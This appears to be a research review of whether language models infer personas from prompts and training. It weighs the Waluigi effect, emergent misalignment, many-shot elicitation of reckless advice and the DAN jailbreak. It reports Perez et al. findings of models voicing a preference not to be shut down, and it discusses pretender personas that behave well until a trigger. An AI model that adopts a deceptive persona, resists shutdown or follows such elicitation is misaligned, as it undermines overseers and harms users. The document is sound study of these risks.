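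Persona inference predicts transfer from a single category of harm if the model considers only personas that are lax about everything, but not if it also considers narrower ones. Suppose the prior is 1 in 10,000 for an assistant that is lax about one category only, and 1 in a million for one that is lax about everything. Examples from that one category fit both equally well, so they never change the odds of 100 to 1 between them. However many examples the prompt contains, the probability of compliance in another category stays at or below about 1%. Examples from several categories rule out the narrow persona, and the probability can then rise toward 100%.

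The same calculation works for two rules, "answer requests on this subject" and "answer every request", so this experiment can't distinguish personas from rules. Copying also remains possible if the match between requests can be loose enough. Anil and colleagues derived their power laws from induction heads, parts of a transformer that find earlier text resembling the current text and make whatever followed it more likely to be produced again. If these heads match requests by general similarity, a wide range of examples is more likely to include one close to the new request.

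### Truthfulness as a shared trait

Accuracy on one subject and accuracy on another are more clearly separate traits, since knowing that blood type doesn't determine personality doesn't help answer a question about climate. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposed that truthful sources resemble one another, for example in how formally they write. A model could then learn to treat them as one kind of speaker and infer from the context whether such a speaker is writing.

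On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the early post-trained model Alpaca answered more truthfully when its prompt contained 20 other questions with true answers. Ten such examples had no substantial effect. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a small dataset, also changed Alpaca's answers to questions it had not seen. The table compares fine-tuning on true answers, on false answers and on two ordinary question-answering datasets, TriviaQA and MS MARCO. The second column of results comes from a separate set of 83 misconceptions.

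| Fine-tuning | Truthful answers, TruthfulQA | Truthful answers, second set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 31% |
| TriviaQA | 24% | 45% |
| MS MARCO | 38% | 49% |

The ordinary datasets didn't make Alpaca more truthful, so general practice at answering questions can't explain the gain. A simpler rule, such as contradicting the question, might explain it. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer, so a model that learned this rule would do well. On the second set, training on true answers raised the score by only 5 percentage points, within the margin of error of about 10. Training on false answers still lowered the score by 23 points there, so the evidence that untruthfulness spreads is stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does.

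Joshi and colleagues also looked for the persona in Alpaca's activations before the model had written an answer. A linear classifier given only the activations for the question predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65%, which was better than guessing. (F1 combines misses and false alarms into one number.) The score rose as the classifier received more of the question. The classifier also did better than guessing in five of the six largest categories of questions, so the subject matter can't be the whole explanation.

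The paper interprets the result as the model inferring a speaker from the question, but also says the signal probably reflects the question's style or its false assumptions. A classifier could do just as well by recognizing trick questions, without inferring a speaker, so the result is weak evidence for a persona.

Their experiment with artificial data is more informative because they controlled which traits went together. They trained small transformers on arithmetic equations, each labeled with the agent that wrote it. Every operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, an operator's true meaning might be addition and its false meaning subtraction, so applying it to 3 and 2 would give 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. In one version of the data, truthful agents used the true meaning of every operator 80–100% of the time and untruthful agents 0–20%. In the other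 version, the agents were truthful about different operators, so no group was truthful overall.

An ideal reasoner would treat the two versions differently. Suppose half the agents are truthful and use an operator's true meaning 90% of the time, while the other half are untruthful and use it 10% of the time. One correct equation from a new agent makes the odds 9 to 1 that the agent is truthful. The probability that this agent will get a different operator right then rises from 50% to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If agents don't fall into such groups, getting one operator right is no general reason to expect the same agent to get another right.

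To test this, Joshi and colleagues included four agents whose training equations used only three of the four operators. They measured the probability the model assigned to each agent using the fourth operator correctly. When the data contained truthful and untruthful groups, the model favored the true answer for the most truthful of these agents and the false answer for the least truthful. Without the groups, there was no clear pattern, and the model even favored the false answer for the most truthful agent. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to a similar agent in the training data that was wrong about the fourth operator.

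Persona inference predicts this kind of transfer, which followed the correlations among speakers in the training data and depended on which agent was answering. Joshi and colleagues also found that the model computed both answers. A classifier could identify the true answer from the model's activations at least 92% of the time, even for the untruthful agents, which suggests that the speaker determines which answer the model selects.

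But the experiment does not test the hardest part of persona inference, which is identifying the writer from the prompt. Each equation came with its agent's name, and the model had learned the agents' habits during training.

### From a life story to a worldview

A prompt can describe someone without naming them. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) prompted Llama 3.3 70B with up to 32 questions and first-person answers about a person's life. They did this for ten historical figures and five general types of people from past eras. They then asked the model who it was, along with open questions such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The more facts the prompt contained, the more fully the model adopted the persona.

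Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether the facts affected the model's internal treatment of beliefs that the prompt never mentioned. They used a truth probe, a classifier that scores how true a statement appears to be from the model's activations, on two kinds of false statement about the same topics. Some were claims the person would have believed, and the others were claims the person would have rejected. Charles Darwin, for example, would have believed that light waves travel through an invisible substance called the aether. Providing 32 biographical facts raised the scores for the believed claims by 0.46 relative to the rejected ones. A system prompt that described the character directly produced a difference of 0.86.

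Neither neutral facts of the same length nor a mix of facts from other personas had this effect, so the prompt's length and question-and-answer format can't explain the result. Copying can't either, because the facts were biographical and the statements were about the person's beliefs.

Part of the effect may come from recognizing a famous person. A model that identifies Darwin can use information about his opinions without having learned which traits usually go together in people. Sturgeon and colleagues included the five general types to reduce the influence of individual biographies. Llama may also have been responding to an implied request, because it had been through post-training, and a user who supplies 32 answers in Darwin's voice probably wants the next one in the same voice.

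The truth probe's scores changed little overall, so the model didn't come to represent the persona's beliefs as true. This is compatible with persona inference, which requires only that the model track what the speaker believes.

### Reckless advice and unrelated questions

The most important form of transfer for safety is from a narrow fault to a generally harmful character. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, then asked it 64 wide-ranging questions. The model gave misaligned replies 31–32% of the time when the advice appeared as example questions and answers, but less than 1% of the time when the same advice appeared as documents to consult.

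The examples still produced misaligned replies 29–31% of the time on the 35 of 64 questions that had nothing to do with money, danger, health or crime. For instance, when asked about loneliness after a move abroad, Gemini recommended cutting off sources of social support to force oneself to adapt. That answer fits a general rule such as "recommend the reckless option", but not a rule about investments.

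Liu and colleagues then varied how they presented one set of eight pieces of financial advice:

| Presentation of the advice | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Worked examples, ending where the next answer belongs | 37.5% |
| Documents to consult | 0% |
| Questions and answers labeled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers labeled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
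| The same log, with a request to continue in that manner | 52.3% |
| Documents, with a request to continue in that manner | 68.0% |

Persona inference easily explains why the documents and other people's cases had almost no effect. Bad advice from other people is evidence about those people, just as Dana's curt posts are evidence about Dana but little evidence about Lee.

The log result is harder to explain, because an assistant's past replies should be excellent evidence about the Assistant, but they had little effect without a request to continue. Liu and colleagues found the same when they put the advice in the model's own earlier turns. Without the request, at most 4.8% of replies were misaligned in either Gemini or Grok 4.1. A strong prior on a well-behaved Assistant doesn't fully explain this, because eight worked examples were enough to overcome that prior in Gemini.

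When the request was present, Gemini's rate rose by about 45 percentage points, whether the advice had come from its own turns or from a software tool's output. Grok's rate with the request reached 35% for financial advice and 19% for sports advice when the advice came from its own turns, but stayed below 2% when it came from a tool. Because the source made little difference for Gemini, its results favor the implied request over persona inference as an explanation. Grok's results fit either explanation, since a model might be more likely to continue its own earlier behavior than a tool's.

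The model was asked to keep the attitude and decision rule of the earlier text as well as its style, which is close to a request for a whole persona. The worked examples included no such request, so they are better evidence of transfer. But a series of questions and answers that ends with a blank for the next answer also prompts the model to continue. Liu and colleagues accept that ordinary instruction following could explain their results.

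The effect also appeared only in some models. It was smaller in Grok than in Gemini, and a version that used false beliefs instead of bad advice had a weak effect on Kimi K2.5. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect. A group of open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, and most refused or became incoherent. In Gemini, the effect of the financial advice was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer prompts as refusals increased.

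Adding more examples eventually weakened the effect, which should not happen if examples only add evidence for a reckless persona. Perhaps a long series of bad advice looks more like an attack, and is therefore weaker evidence about the Assistant. That would be compatible with persona inference, but nobody could have used the original two-persona model to calculate when the effect would start to weaken.

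Some long-context studies report that the length of a prompt matters more than the content of its examples. If so, a long prompt could produce several unwanted traits at once, which would look like cross-trait transfer. Length probably doesn't explain Liu and colleagues' main result, which appeared with only eight examples and disappeared when the same advice came as documents.

### Training as evidence about a character

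In the persona selection model, training also provides evidence about a persona. After training on insecure code, models began expressing a wish to harm people, a result known as emergent misalignment. Under the persona selection model, this would be cross-trait transfer, because someone who secretly puts vulnerabilities into code is more likely than average to be malicious. An explanation without personas is that training strengthens a general tendency toward harmful output, because one broad change is easier to learn than a change restricted to code.

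*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for the cause inside the model. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into many distinct features, to compare models before and after harmful fine-tuning. Strengthening a feature they associated with a "toxic persona" made the model more misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misalignment. A small amount of harmless training data, even on unrelated subjects, could reverse the misalignment.

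*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in models that had been well behaved. The web pages most closely linked to these features often contained stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. This supports the claim that pre-training supplies the material, but the features might represent a genre of hostile writing rather than a kind of person. The same fine-tuning suppressed features related to the assistant's identity, which fits a change of speaker somewhat better than a change of genre.

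Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether fine-tuning needs these internal directions to produce broad misalignment. Removing persona-related directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the persona-related directions to a model without harmful fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its replies misaligned.

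Nadaf also considered a mechanical explanation, in which the weight changes from different kinds of bad data add up. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects produced more broad misalignment than this effect and the greater variety of data could together explain. However, all the measurements come from one 14-billion-parameter model. Removing the directions also eliminated the narrow behavior the model was supposed to learn. The directions may therefore be necessary for learning to give bad advice at all, not specifically for generalizing from it.

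If prompts and training both provide evidence about the same set of personas, they should have similar effects inside the model. Sturgeon and colleagues found a large difference, using a scale from 0 for false statements to 1 for true ones. Training in a historical persona raised the scores of that person's beliefs by only 0.05 in Llama, while emergent misalignment raised the scores of false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28. The statements differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that harmful fine-tuning does more than select another character to play.

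Models trained on insecure code did not become broadly misaligned when the training prompts asked for insecure code, a technique called inoculation prompting. According to Marks and colleagues, this is because writing insecure code on request shows only obedience. But the models may instead have learned to misbehave only when a prompt resembles the training prompts.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) helps to separate these explanations. The researchers trained models on insecure code with a system prompt that described the assistant as malicious and evil. The models behaved well without a system prompt, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought out broad misalignment. Prompts about code are more informative because they don't already describe a bad character. "You write insecure code" brought out some misalignment, and so did "You write secure code". An association with the training task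 explains the secure-code result better than a malicious persona does, since a promise of secure code should make that persona less likely.

The persona account also implies that one underlying change should affect behavior across many areas. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often models show a trained trait in different areas, including areas absent from the training data. On a probit scale, which converts percentages into positions on a bell curve, the rates in different areas followed a straight line across several model families. This is consistent with a single underlying quantity, but a general rule for the behavior could also produce a straight line, because the study defines a persona as one consistent pattern of behavior, such as being unsafe or sycophantic.

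How far a trained behavior spreads may depend on the context in which the model learned it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) explains the spread by comparing the persona that the training context brings out with the model's default persona. This comparison could explain both behavior that stays tied to one prompt and behavior that spreads widely, provided researchers can identify the relevant personas before measuring the spread.

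*Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closest to testing sensitivity to the speaker. The researchers trained models on stories in which characters responded to the same kind of trigger in opposing ways, and the Assistant adopted the behavior of the character that resembled it more. It also did this when the trigger, an instruction not to recommend something, came in the first message, though less often than in longer conversations. A general rule learned from the stories would not explain why the Assistant followed one character over the other. The researchers found similar results in base models, where a few examples in the prompt set up the persona and an implied request is a less likely explanation.

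## Does the argument for the Waluigi effect go through?

If training is evidence about a character, the Waluigi effect needs some reason why training on helpful replies would not simply count against a harmful persona. Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, from March 2023, combines three claims that can be true or false separately:

- training a model to have a trait makes the opposite trait easier to elicit;
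- conversations tend to fall into the opposite persona and then stay there;
- training on human feedback makes the problem worse.

Nardo gives the example of a prompt in which Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants, and Bob agrees. Bob may be sincere (a "luigi"), or he may secretly love croissants and be lying (a "waluigi"). Both characters would have given the same replies so far, so the model should assign some probability to each.

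### Three reasons to expect the opposite

Rules tend to appear where people break them. In Nardo's example, a forum bans discussion of pink elephants, which makes a reader expect pink elephants to come up. Bayes' theorem supports this inference if the ban is more common on forums with the problem. Suppose 1% of forums have trouble with pink elephants, and half of those have the ban, compared with one in a thousand of the others. A forum with the ban then has an 83% chance of trouble. A politeness rule is much weaker evidence because most forums have one. If 60% of rude forums and 50% of polite ones have a politeness rule, the rule multiplies the odds of a rude forum by only 1.2. In the earlier forum example, one ordinary post halves the odds of a rude poster, which more than cancels this increase.

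This argument requires only statistics about what appears together in a document, not personas. It is also about prompts, whereas Nardo defines the effect as a result of training. Training can reward polite replies without stating any rule, which leaves the model no rule to treat as a sign of trouble. The croissant example has the same limitation because it is also a prompt.

Nardo also argues that a character's opposite takes few extra bits to specify. The post describes ChatGPT's character as a list of traits with a number for each, such as polite +0.8, racist −0.7 and smart +0.3. Most of the information goes into defining the traits, and reversing a trait only requires changing its sign. Once training has located the helpful character, locating the harmful one should take little more information.

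Suppose that defining the traits takes 30 bits and choosing the sign takes 1. Before training, a prompt must supply all 31 bits to elicit the bad character. If training supplies the 30 bits, the prompt only has to supply the 1 bit for the sign. But training on good behavior also provides evidence against the bad sign. If it provides k bits, the prompt has to supply 1 + k bits, and the bad character is easier to elicit than before training only if k is less than 30. The argument accounts for the bits needed to describe the bad character but omits the k bits of evidence against it.

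The saving is also small for familiar traits. A base model has already learned what "rude" means, so a short prompt can make it rude before anyone trains it to be polite. Reversing every sign in the ChatGPT profile would make the character stupid as well as rude and racist. To get a harmful character who is still smart, a prompt has to specify which signs to reverse, which takes up to one bit per trait. None of this depends on a speaker, since a task rule such as "answer correctly" also has an opposite that is easy to specify.

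The remaining argument is that stories pair heroes with villains. Nardo suggests that a reader of *101 Dalmatians* who learns that Roger and Anita love dogs and want a family can guess that someone like Cruella de Vil will turn up. But Cruella is a separate character, so a model that keeps track of speakers should predict that a villain will appear, not that Roger will become one. For the argument to apply to an assistant, the training text must contain enough stories in which a good character turns out to be bad. One commenter on the post thinks such twists are more common than villains turning good, while others point to the many stories of redemption, but nobody in the discussion counted how often each occurs.

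The Waluigi argument is the only one of the three that requires persona inference when applied to an assistant, because the model has to assign some probability to the hypothesis that one particular speaker, who has behaved well so far, is only pretending.

### Does a long conversation end with Waluigi?

Nardo conjectures that waluigis are "attractor states", which a conversation eventually enters and doesn't leave. Nardo argues that a single declaration of love for croissants would rule out the sincere Bob, but nothing the sincere Bob is likely to say would rule out the pretender, who imitates him. Each reply is therefore another chance for the pretender to reveal himself. As evidence, Nardo cites conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile and did not become friendly again.

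A commenter tested the argument with a toy model. Luigi always says A, while Waluigi says A or B with equal probability, and at the start the two are equally likely. An A is twice as likely from Luigi, so each one doubles the odds in his favor. After n replies of A and none of B,

$$P(\text{Waluigi}) = \frac{1}{2^n + 1}, \qquad P(\text{no B in } n \text{ replies}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^{n+1}}$$

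After ten As, the probability of Waluigi is 1/1,025, or about 0.1%. The chance that a B appears within the first ten replies is 49.95%, and the chance of seeing one never exceeds 50%, however long the conversation lasts.

The same limit follows from the martingale property, under which a consistent reasoner's expected next belief equals its present one. The first reply has a 75% chance of being A, which would lower the probability of Waluigi from 50% to one third. Otherwise it is B, which raises the probability to 100%. The average is 0.75 × 33.3% + 0.25 × 100% = 50%, so it doesn't change. One large increase in the probability of Waluigi balances many small decreases. Since the average stays constant, the chance that Waluigi ever becomes certain can't exceed his prior probability. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, he becomes certain in at most 1 of every 1,000 conversations. This limit holds for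 text the model generates by itself, but not for text a user chooses in order to bring out Waluigi.

The original argument fails because it considers replies one at a time. No single reply is both likely from Luigi and very unlikely from Waluigi, but a sequence of replies can be. Luigi is certain to give ten As in a row, while Waluigi has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so.

Nardo accepted that the commenters might be right about the mathematics, but suggested that training has already eliminated any waluigi who slips half the time. Those left would be deceptive from the start, each with a different trigger phrase. If a waluigi says only A until he meets his trigger, a series of As neither lowers nor raises his probability. The chance that the character turns therefore still can't exceed the waluigi's prior probability.

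The claim that the change is permanent also depends on Luigi never saying B. If he says it once in 100 replies, a single B makes the odds 50 to 1 in favor of Waluigi, but six As make Luigi the more likely character again. Commenters gave examples of good characters who pretend to be bad. Nardo agreed that a model must allow for such double agents but guessed that they are rare. Nardo also pointed out that a double agent would still produce the forbidden content while pretending, so which character is speaking may matter little for safety.

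### What limited memory changes

In the toy model, evidence against Waluigi accumulates forever, but a language model can use only the text that fits in its context window. Another commenter therefore supposed that the model sees only the last ten replies. The probability of Waluigi then can't fall below 1/1,025. Waluigi says B half the time, so each further reply has at least a 1 in 2,050 chance of being a B, and the first B comes after about 2,050 further replies on average. The commenter also assumed that Waluigi says only B after his first B. From then on, there is always a B in the window, so Luigi can't return. Under these assumptions, every conversation eventually ends with Waluigi.

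That result depends on the assumption about what Waluigi does once exposed. If he kept choosing between A and B at random, ten As in a row would eventually push the last B out of the window, after 2,046 replies on average. The model would then go back to treating Luigi as almost certain, and another B would follow about 2,050 replies later. It would alternate between these two states forever, spending about half its time in each, which matches the even prior. So forgetting alone doesn't favor Waluigi. The model settles on him only if he can imitate Luigi for a while and then stops for good.

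The waiting time depends heavily on how much the model remembers and how often Waluigi slips. With a window of 20 replies, the first B takes about 2.1 million replies instead of 2,050. If Waluigi slips only once in 1,000 replies, even a window of 1,000 leaves his probability at 27%, and a B takes about 3,700 replies. Limited memory matters most when Waluigi rarely slips. A model's effective memory may also be much shorter than its context window, as Gupta and colleagues' coin-flip results suggest. But a model that strongly discounts old text would forget a B just as quickly, unless Waluigi kept producing more.

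Nardo agreed that a finite window favors waluigis but conceded that "the waluigi transitions aren't inevitable". A conversation can also get stuck in other states, such as endlessly repeating the same word. The remaining conjecture is that some conversations may switch to a waluigi and not switch back, at a rate that depends on the prior, the memory and the pretender's behavior.

### Does human feedback strengthen the pretender?

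In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's replies, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. A waluigi who hides his views gives the same well-rated replies as a luigi, so Nardo concludes that RLHF selects for both.

One commenter put this in numbers, with Luigi, Waluigi and the openly bad Bowser each starting at a probability of one third. If RLHF eliminates Bowser, Waluigi's probability rises to one half, but so does Luigi's. The odds between them stay the same, and the total probability of a bad character falls from two thirds to one half. The proportional drop is much larger if pretenders start out rare. If 90% of characters are sincere, 9.9% are openly bad and 0.1% are pretenders, eliminating the openly bad ones cuts the total for bad characters from 10% to 0.11%, all of them pretenders. On this argument, RLHF fails to remove pretenders but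 doesn't make them more likely relative to sincere characters.

Another commenter objected that the same reasoning would apply to a character who behaves like Luigi for now but later defects and rants about toaster ovens. He would also earn good ratings, but nobody expects RLHF to strengthen him. Training changes a model in response to the replies the model produces, so it doesn't strengthen a character who would have earned good ratings but never affects those replies. To show that RLHF strengthens waluigis, Nardo would need to identify a causal path by which it strengthens them more than it strengthens luigis.

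Nardo tentatively suggested that characters see training eliminate their badly behaved neighbors and become deceptive to survive. Commenters replied that a model doesn't contain a population of characters who watch one another. Training adjusts a single set of weights, and with it a single distribution over characters.

A different commenter proposed a more plausible path that involves no personas. Suppose part of a network produces good behavior when an internal feature is positive and the opposite behavior when the feature is negative. If the feature is always positive during training, RLHF strengthens the whole mechanism, including the half that training never activates. A prompt that makes the feature negative would then produce stronger bad behavior than it did before RLHF. The commenter had found that a small control agent became incompetent when an extra input moved far from its training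 value, and that unusual prompts could reverse the sign of some neurons in GPT-2 small. Another commenter noted that incompetence is not the opposite of good behavior. This path is still a conjecture, but unlike the survival of pretenders, it would make the opposite behavior easier to elicit.

### Still possible, or easier?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, calculated how long a prompt has to be to bring out an undesired behavior. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

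$$P = \alpha P_- + (1 - \alpha) P_+$$

Here α is the prior weight of the bad component. Each sentence gets a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and sentences from the bad component must score at most some negative number γ on average, whatever the prompt. The two components must also remain distinguishable, so that each sentence drawn from the bad one adds more than β to its log-odds on average. Under these assumptions, Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt of length

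$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

in sentences brings the model's average score below γ + ε. The first term is nearly the crossover point for two personas, with the prior log-odds divided by the evidence per sentence. The other two cover the extra evidence needed to make the bad component dominate.

For example, with α at about 1 in 500 million, β at 5 and ε at 0.1, five sentences are enough. Squaring α, to about 1 in 2.5 × 10¹⁷, raises the number of sentences only to nine. A long enough prompt will work however small α is.

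Any language model can be written as a mixture, so the theorem's substance lies in its other assumptions. The most demanding is that each additional sentence keeps separating the components, however long the prompt already is. Wolf and colleagues also prove a version in which the separation gradually weakens. The components can be different sources of training text, and the proof does not require them to be personas.

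They tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, a model from 2023. They had no way to extract its bad component, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used sentences from that copy as the prompt. They estimated a crossover at about three sentences, based on how the chat model's predictions approached the copy's. The chat model's replies turned bad after a similar number of sentences. Adding a standard prompt that asked for good behavior delayed this by about one sentence.

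The theorem shows that the bad behavior is still possible after training, not that it is easier to elicit. Taken alone, a lower α means that eliciting the behavior takes a longer prompt, which is the opposite of the Waluigi effect. The same paper extends the proof to conversations, and that result conflicts with the drift Nardo described. Early in a conversation, the model's own replies probably come from the good component and count as evidence for it, so a user has to supply more bad text than in a single prompt.

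Training could make the behavior easier to elicit if it also raised β. This is plausible because if a model's good component almost never writes a hostile sentence, one hostile sentence in the prompt is very strong evidence for the bad component. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times as large in the RLHF version as in the pre-trained model for both behaviors they tested (agreeableness and opposition to immigration).

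A fivefold rise in β moves the crossover to a shorter prompt only if log(1/α) rises less than fivefold. If the bad component had a prior of 1 in 20 before training, the two effects would cancel if training lowered that prior to 1 in 20⁵, or 1 in 3.2 million. With any smaller prior, the crossover would require a longer prompt than before training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF makes undesired behavior more accessible, and they note that pre-trained models already take little effort to provoke.

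### A theorem about a fixed total

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, claim a stronger result, in which strengthening Luigi forces a model to strengthen Waluigi as well. Their personas combine by multiplication:

$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{w_i}, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

P_i(o) is the probability that persona i gives to outcome o, w_i is the persona's weight, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This product behaves very differently from the mixture in persona inference. If one persona insults people 50% of the time and another 0.01% of the time, an equal mixture produces an insult 25% of the time, but a product with equal weights does so about 1% of the time. The mixture represents the model's uncertainty about which persona is speaking, whereas in the product every persona influences every outcome,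 so a persona that gives an outcome a very low probability can nearly rule it out.

The theorem supposes that Luigi's weight increases while the model's overall output barely changes. To offset Luigi's gain, either personas that shift the output in the opposite direction must gain weight, or personas that shift it in the same direction must lose weight. For example, Luigi and Waluigi could both gain 0.1 while a persona neutral between them loses 0.2. But Luigi could also gain 0.1 while a nearly identical polite persona loses 0.1, and then no Waluigi is needed.

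Lee and colleagues also state that Waluigi's weight must rise in the special case where he is the only persona opposed to Luigi and none of the others loses weight. These conditions can't hold together with a nearly unchanged output. The weights must add up to 1, so if Luigi gains weight and none of the others loses any, Waluigi must lose at least as much as Luigi gains. Both changes push the output toward Luigi.

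They also prove that bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing him can reduce harmful outcomes more than reinforcing Luigi alone, for the same small change in output. The proof relies on Waluigi adding a new direction in which training can adjust the model. Any new direction related to the harmful outcomes would do the same, whether or not it opposes Luigi. The comparison also omits the change needed to bring Waluigi out.

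Even where Waluigi's weight rises, the theorem doesn't imply that he is easier to elicit. It assumes the overall output stays nearly the same, so the probability of a harmful reply does too. Successful training would break this assumption, because its purpose is to change the output. Eliciting a persona also involves changing the prompt, but the analysis considers the model at a single point in a text and doesn't cover how a different prompt would change its output. Lee and colleagues present the result as a theoretical baseline and describe "Luigi" and "Waluigi" as heuristic names for components of a probability model, which need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained network.

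## Has training in a trait been seen to make its opposite easier to elicit?

A claim that training makes a trait's opposite easier to elicit needs a baseline, and the arguments for the Waluigi effect don't include one. Suppose a base model insults users half the time after 6 rude examples in the prompt, and developers then train it to be polite. If the trained model needs 40 rude examples to reach that rate, rudeness has become harder to elicit but is still possible, whereas if it needs 3, rudeness has become easier to elicit. Both outcomes would support the weak claim that the opposite of a trained trait stays reachable, but only the second would support the strong claim that the opposite is easier to elicit after training than before. Researchers could also count the rude examples needed to retrain the model, instead of those needed in the prompt.

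Even if the number of examples needed to elicit rudeness drops from 6 to 3 after politeness training, the reason might be that post-training makes a model quicker to pick up any pattern from examples. A researcher could check this by repeating the count for an unrelated, equally rare trait, such as answering in rhyme. If rhyme also takes half as many examples as before, the politeness training has had no special effect on rudeness.

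Many-shot jailbreaking already supports the weak version, so only the strong version would be surprising.

### Bing and the first evidence

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* cites as evidence Bing conversations from a published list of cases in which the chatbot, also known as Sydney, turned hostile and stayed that way.

The list can't show how often this happened, because people compiled it from conversations that went wrong. One commenter had never seen such a switch and suspected that the quick ones were cherry-picked. The lack of recoveries in the list is also weak evidence, since a user who gets an apology after one rude reply has less reason to publish the exchange. And once a transcript contains several hostile replies, almost any account predicts another hostile reply, including the account that the model is simply copying the earlier ones.

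The list also includes no conversations with the same model before its training, so there is no baseline. Another commenter mentioned a popular speculation that Bing's chatbot had received less human-feedback training than ChatGPT, or none. If so, its hostility would be a sign of too little training, and the Waluigi effect would not be needed to explain it.

Nardo's other main evidence is a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues, which does compare different amounts of training. According to a summary Nardo quotes, the models expressed a preference not to be shut down and a willingness to coordinate with other AIs, among other worrying views. Most of these tendencies increased with model size and the number of human-feedback training steps.

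That is evidence of an unwanted side effect, but these views are not clearly the opposite of anything the training taught. A model trained to be helpful might object to being shut down because shutdown would stop it from helping. The study measured how often models expressed the views, and a rise in that rate also doesn't show that the opposite of a trained trait takes fewer examples to elicit.

Nardo also counts jailbreaks as evidence, such as the "Do Anything Now" prompt, which turned ChatGPT into a rebellious character called DAN. A successful jailbreak shows that the behavior survived training. It supports the strong version only if the behavior takes less effort to elicit than it did before training. Lee and colleagues call the Waluigi effect an "empirical phenomenon", citing Nardo's post and research on prompt steering and role play. Eliciting bad behavior by these methods supports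 only the weak version unless someone also tries them on the untrained model.

### Where do long conversations drift?

If waluigis are attractor states, as Nardo conjectured, long conversations should move a model toward the opposite of what training taught it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarizes several studies of persona drift, in which a model moves away from the personality its developers specified. In one, from 2024, Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of chatting with itself. But a model can drift from its usual persona without adopting the opposite one.

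The same paper describes a view that, when no human is in the conversation, a model's character converges to the mode that training reinforced most. Nardo's conjecture implies nearly the opposite, since training reinforces the well-behaved character. But the convergence view is a proposed interpretation, and the paper's summary of it includes no measurement that would settle the question.

*The Assistant Axis* tested whether the meaning of a user's message predicted how close the model's next reply would be to the default Assistant, using 15,000 messages from long conversations with each model. Requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations and how-to guides kept the models close to the default. Models drifted from it when users asked them to reflect on their own processes or describe their experience, requested creative writing in a particular voice, or disclosed emotional vulnerability.

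This pattern doesn't fit the simple argument that each reply is another chance for a waluigi to reveal itself. That argument implies that a long session of technical questions should be about as risky as an equally long conversation about the model's inner life. The direction of the drift doesn't fit well either. A model that writes in a poet's voice at the user's request has moved away from the Assistant, but the poet may be kind.

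Measurements of drift can't easily test the strong version of the claim. A base model has no trained Assistant persona to drift from, so there is no measurement from before the training to compare them with.

### Training the trait back out

Retraining experiments test the claim more directly because researchers can control how much a model is trained in each trait. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B in a trait and then in its opposite. In one task, the models first learned from favorable film reviews, and a classifier measured how many of their continuations of reviews were positive. In the other, they first learned from safe replies to users, and another model scored the safety of their answers. The first stage used 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples of the trait, and the second used between 100 and 2,000 examples of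 its opposite.

Models with more training in the desired trait started with better scores, but in the second stage their scores fell faster, then slowed and leveled off lower than those of models with less training. Ji and colleagues call the rapid fall "rebound" and explain it as a return to the distribution the model learned in pre-training. They argue that scores fell quickly while the models were far from that distribution and slowly once they were near it.

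Some of their other results fit this explanation. Larger models fell faster at first and more slowly later, and so did models with more pre-training. The pattern also appeared when the researchers trained in the negative trait first, so it doesn't depend on the first trait being good. This result doesn't count against the Waluigi effect, though, since Nardo's arguments about opposites apply to bad traits as well as good ones.

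A return to the pre-training distribution doesn't fully explain why the more heavily trained models ended up lower. As its score falls, a heavily trained model reaches the score at which a lightly trained model started. If nothing but distance from the pre-training distribution mattered, it would then follow the lightly trained model's path with a delay and never fall below it. The extra training must have changed something that the score doesn't capture.

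Nardo's argument about traits and their signs offers one possible explanation. Training on 10,000 favorable film reviews teaches a model both to write film reviews and to praise films. Negative reviews then have to change only the sentiment, because the model has already learned the form. This explanation doesn't require the model to represent a reviewer. A researcher could test it by replacing most of the favorable reviews with neutral ones and seeing whether the model still turned negative as quickly.

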